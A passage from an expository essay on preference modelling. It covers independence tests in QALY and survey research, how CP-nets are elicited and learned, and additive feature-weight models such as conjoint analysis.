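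The first row conflicts with the definitions. Any ranking that satisfies a set of statements on the strong reading also satisfies them on the ceteris paribus reading, so a student whose statements are contradictory on the ceteris paribus reading must also have contradictory statements on the strong one. The first percentage therefore cannot be higher than the second. Swapping the two figures would remove the conflict, but the text of the study gives them in the same order. Perhaps the researchers used different statements for different readings. The numbers of students don't match either. Contradictions in 36.6% and 10% of thirty cases would leave 19 and 27 students, but the second row uses 26 and 29.

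The ceteris paribus figure is also odd for another reason. If the researchers had kept only statements that held ceteris paribus in a student's ranking, the ranking would have satisfied them all, so no contradictions could have arisen. They must have accepted some statements on a looser basis, which favours the looser readings. Every strict ranking fits either "fish over meat" or "meat over fish" on the optimistic reading, but only one random ranking in eight fits either on the ceteris paribus reading.

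The second row has a similar bias. A student's favourite is more likely to be near the top if a method puts many menus there, and a method that ranked all eight menus equally would score a perfect 0. In the study's worked example, the optimistic method sorts the menus into three levels and the ceteris paribus method into five.

Comparing all the menus is fairer, and on that measure the four readings hardly differ. The study reports only one significant difference, which favours the strong reading over the pessimistic one, although da Silva Neves and Kaci take it as broad confirmation of their other results. None of the readings did well. Two unrelated strict rankings of eight menus differ by about 2.6 places per menu on average, not much more than the distances in the last row. This comparison is rough because the computed rankings contain ties.

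Even without these problems, the experiment could not show what people mean by a preference statement, because the researchers computed the statements from the menus. A more direct test would be to have people state a preference in their own words and then ask which comparisons between menus they think it commits them to. Researchers could also check whether a diner who says "I prefer fish to meat" and then chooses meat with red wine over fish with red wine withdraws the statement or calls the choice an exception.

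### Testing independence by changing what is fixed

Preferential independence is easier to test because it does not depend on what a speaker means. The analyst asks for a preference between two options that share some values, changes the shared values in both, and asks again. Yaman and desJardins give the example of a traveller who would rather visit Paris than Orlando, but would choose Orlando if the children were coming. The analyst can find this dependence by asking about the two cities once without the children and once with them. If the answers agreed, they would show only that the children's presence makes no difference to the preference between these two cities.

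People also make mistakes. If someone's preference is independent but they give the wrong answer 10% of the time, their two answers will differ in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. The analyst therefore needs to know how often people change their answers when they get the same question twice. The analyst can also count the switches in each direction across a group. Random mistakes should produce about as many switches from Paris to Orlando as from Orlando to Paris, while a shared dependence on the children would produce more in one direction.

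Treadwell (1998), in *Tests of Preferential Independence in the QALY Model*, tested independence in this way for health. Health economists often value a course of health by scoring the quality of each year and adding up the scores, which gives *quality-adjusted life years*. Each year is then a feature, and adding the scores requires independence. If two 30-year profiles have the same state of health in year 12, changing both to the same new state in that year should not reverse the preference between them. Treadwell ran 27 such tests with 98 people, and independence held reliably in all of them. It also mostly held in 15 further tests that he designed to be more sensitive to violations.

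This is good evidence for that kind of choice, but the counts are of tests, not of people who passed every test. *The additive utility assumption of the QALY model revisited* (Bleichrodt and Filko, 2008) reports a student survey that tested the stronger condition needed for utility to be a sum over years. Individual students violated the condition, but their violations cancelled out, so the group as a whole satisfied it. That may be good enough for an agency that adds up a treatment's benefits over thousands of patients, but it is not much help to a doctor advising one patient.

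Political preferences look less independent. Lacy and Niou, in *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections*, discuss voters whose view on one issue depends on another, such as those who want tax cuts only if spending falls too. If a pollster asks such a voter about taxes first, the voter has to guess what will happen to spending. If the pollster asks about spending first, the voter may have a particular outcome in mind, and the answer on taxes may change. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) reports two survey experiments that support this. Preferences that depended on other issues explained the question-order effects, while respondents' political knowledge, party loyalty and ideology did not.

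In some choices, we should expect independence to fail. Birnbaum (2010) applies the same kind of test to gambles, whose features are the prizes and their probabilities. His condition, *interactive independence*, requires that changing a feature both gambles share never reverses the choice. Suppose one gamble pays £100 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and another pays £50 with probability p and otherwise £20. When p is 10%, the average payments are £10 and £23. When p is 90%, they are £90 and £47. Anyone who goes by the average will switch from the second gamble to the first, because the probability determines how much each prize matters, whereas years of health don't affect one another in such an obvious way.

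### Asking people for a CP-net

Boutilier and colleagues expected users to supply their own CP-nets. In a 2016 tutorial on learning CP-nets, Thomas Allen says people often claim that the nets are easy to elicit. He describes an experiment in which participants made choices and then drew "a map" of how they had made them, using a blank diagram and tables after practising on an example. Allen lists reliance on introspection among the limitations of current methods. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith report in *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search* that psychologists consider direct elicitation suspect. People may describe a different rule from the one they used to choose.

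The alternative is to ask only for comparisons between outcomes and infer the net from the answers. Allen counts 12 acyclic nets for two features with two values each, 488 for three such features, 481,776 for four and about 158 billion for five. A question with two possible answers can at best halve the number of candidates, so identifying a net over five features takes at least 38 questions in the worst case. Identifying a complete strict ranking of the 32 outcomes would take at least 118.

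Koriche and Zanuttini (2009, 2010) studied how a program should choose its questions. The program asks about pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature, and each question depends on the earlier answers. According to Allen, the number of questions is polynomial in general, and logarithmic in the number of features for tree-shaped nets with two-valued features. A net with more arrows and tables still needs more questions.

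A program can find a parent this quickly by halving the set of candidate features with each question. Suppose a diner prefers white wine to red in one dinner and red to white in another, and the two dinners differ in sixteen other features. The program changes eight of the sixteen in the first dinner to their values in the second, and asks about the wine again. If the preference has reversed, at least one of those eight features matters; otherwise, at least one of the other eight does. Three more questions narrow the search to a single feature, which must be a parent of the wine. Finding two dinners with opposite preferences to start from is harder, though a shop might find them when a customer rejects its recommendation.

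### Learning from choices people have already made

A shop that has only a record of past purchases can't choose its questions, and the options its customers compared usually differ in several features. The program must then decide what to infer about the net from each choice. Allen reports that Athienitou and Dimopoulos proposed looking for a net that entails every observed choice in 2007. Lang and Mengin later studied several ways for a net to fit the data, including this one.

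Suppose a customer chooses a laptop with a better screen and a worse battery over one with a worse screen and a better battery. A net with no arrows contains only unconditional preferences, and it entails a choice only when every difference between the options counts in favour of the chosen one. To entail this choice, the net must therefore include a preference for the worse battery as well as the better screen. A program can easily find such a net or rule one out, because each choice fixes the preferred value of every feature on which the two options differ, and the program only has to check for conflicts. But the resulting net treats every drawback the customer accepted as something the customer preferred.

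The easy problem gives the wrong answer for customers who make trade-offs, so it makes more sense to require only that the net does not contradict any choice. We then learn from each purchase that at least one of the differences favours the chosen laptop, but not which one. Finding preferred values that meet all of these "at least one" conditions is NP-complete, even though the net has no arrows.

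Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009), in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, also prove that learning is intractable under several simplifying assumptions. They then give an algorithm that finds a net entailing all the observed comparisons, provided the comparisons meet certain further conditions. With enough examples, this net will very probably predict most of the user's later preferences correctly. Comparisons from people who make mistakes, or whose preferences don't fit an acyclic net, may not meet those conditions, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

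Evidence from real users came late. Michael and Papageorgiou describe their 2013 study, *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, as the first empirical investigation of an algorithm that learns CP-nets reliably and efficiently. It appeared fourteen years after Boutilier and colleagues introduced the nets. In 2016 Allen wrote that there were no databases of CP-nets, and his thesis from the same year, *CP-nets: From Theory to Practice*, adds that data on people's preferences over options with many features are not readily available. Allen, Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, observe that researchers usually choose a model on the assumption that it describes people's preferences accurately, and they argue for involving people in the work. The simulated travellers who chose flights for Brafman and colleagues cannot test that assumption,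 and neither can randomly generated nets.

### Sums in current practice

Much of the recent work on elicitation avoids conditional preferences by assuming that an option's value is the sum of its features' values. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses large language models to help with the "cold start" problem, in which a system has to estimate a new user's preferences from very few choices. It represents those preferences by a weight for each feature that stays the same in every choice. A random error accounts for choices that the weights do not explain.

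A model that gives each feature a single weight can make a conditional preference look like indecision. Suppose a diner always chooses white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup, and a program is trained on equal numbers of each choice. The single weight for white wine has to fit both, so the program sets it to zero and predicts a 50% chance of either wine whatever the soup. Adding a feature for whether the wine suits the soup would solve the problem, but the person building the model has to identify that feature.

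Some evidence suggests that these sums miss something. *Conjoint analysis*, a standard method in market research, estimates how much each feature of a product contributes to people's choices, usually with a linear model. *ConjointNet* (2025) replaces the linear model with neural networks, which can represent interactions between features, and predicts people's preferences better on two public datasets, one of them about cars. This doesn't prove that the preferences were conditional, because a linear model also assumes that each extra unit of a feature is worth the same as the last. It can therefore fail for a buyer whose preferences are additive but who cares more about the first £1,000 off the price than the second. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could compare the neural networks with a sum in which each feature's term can take any shape.
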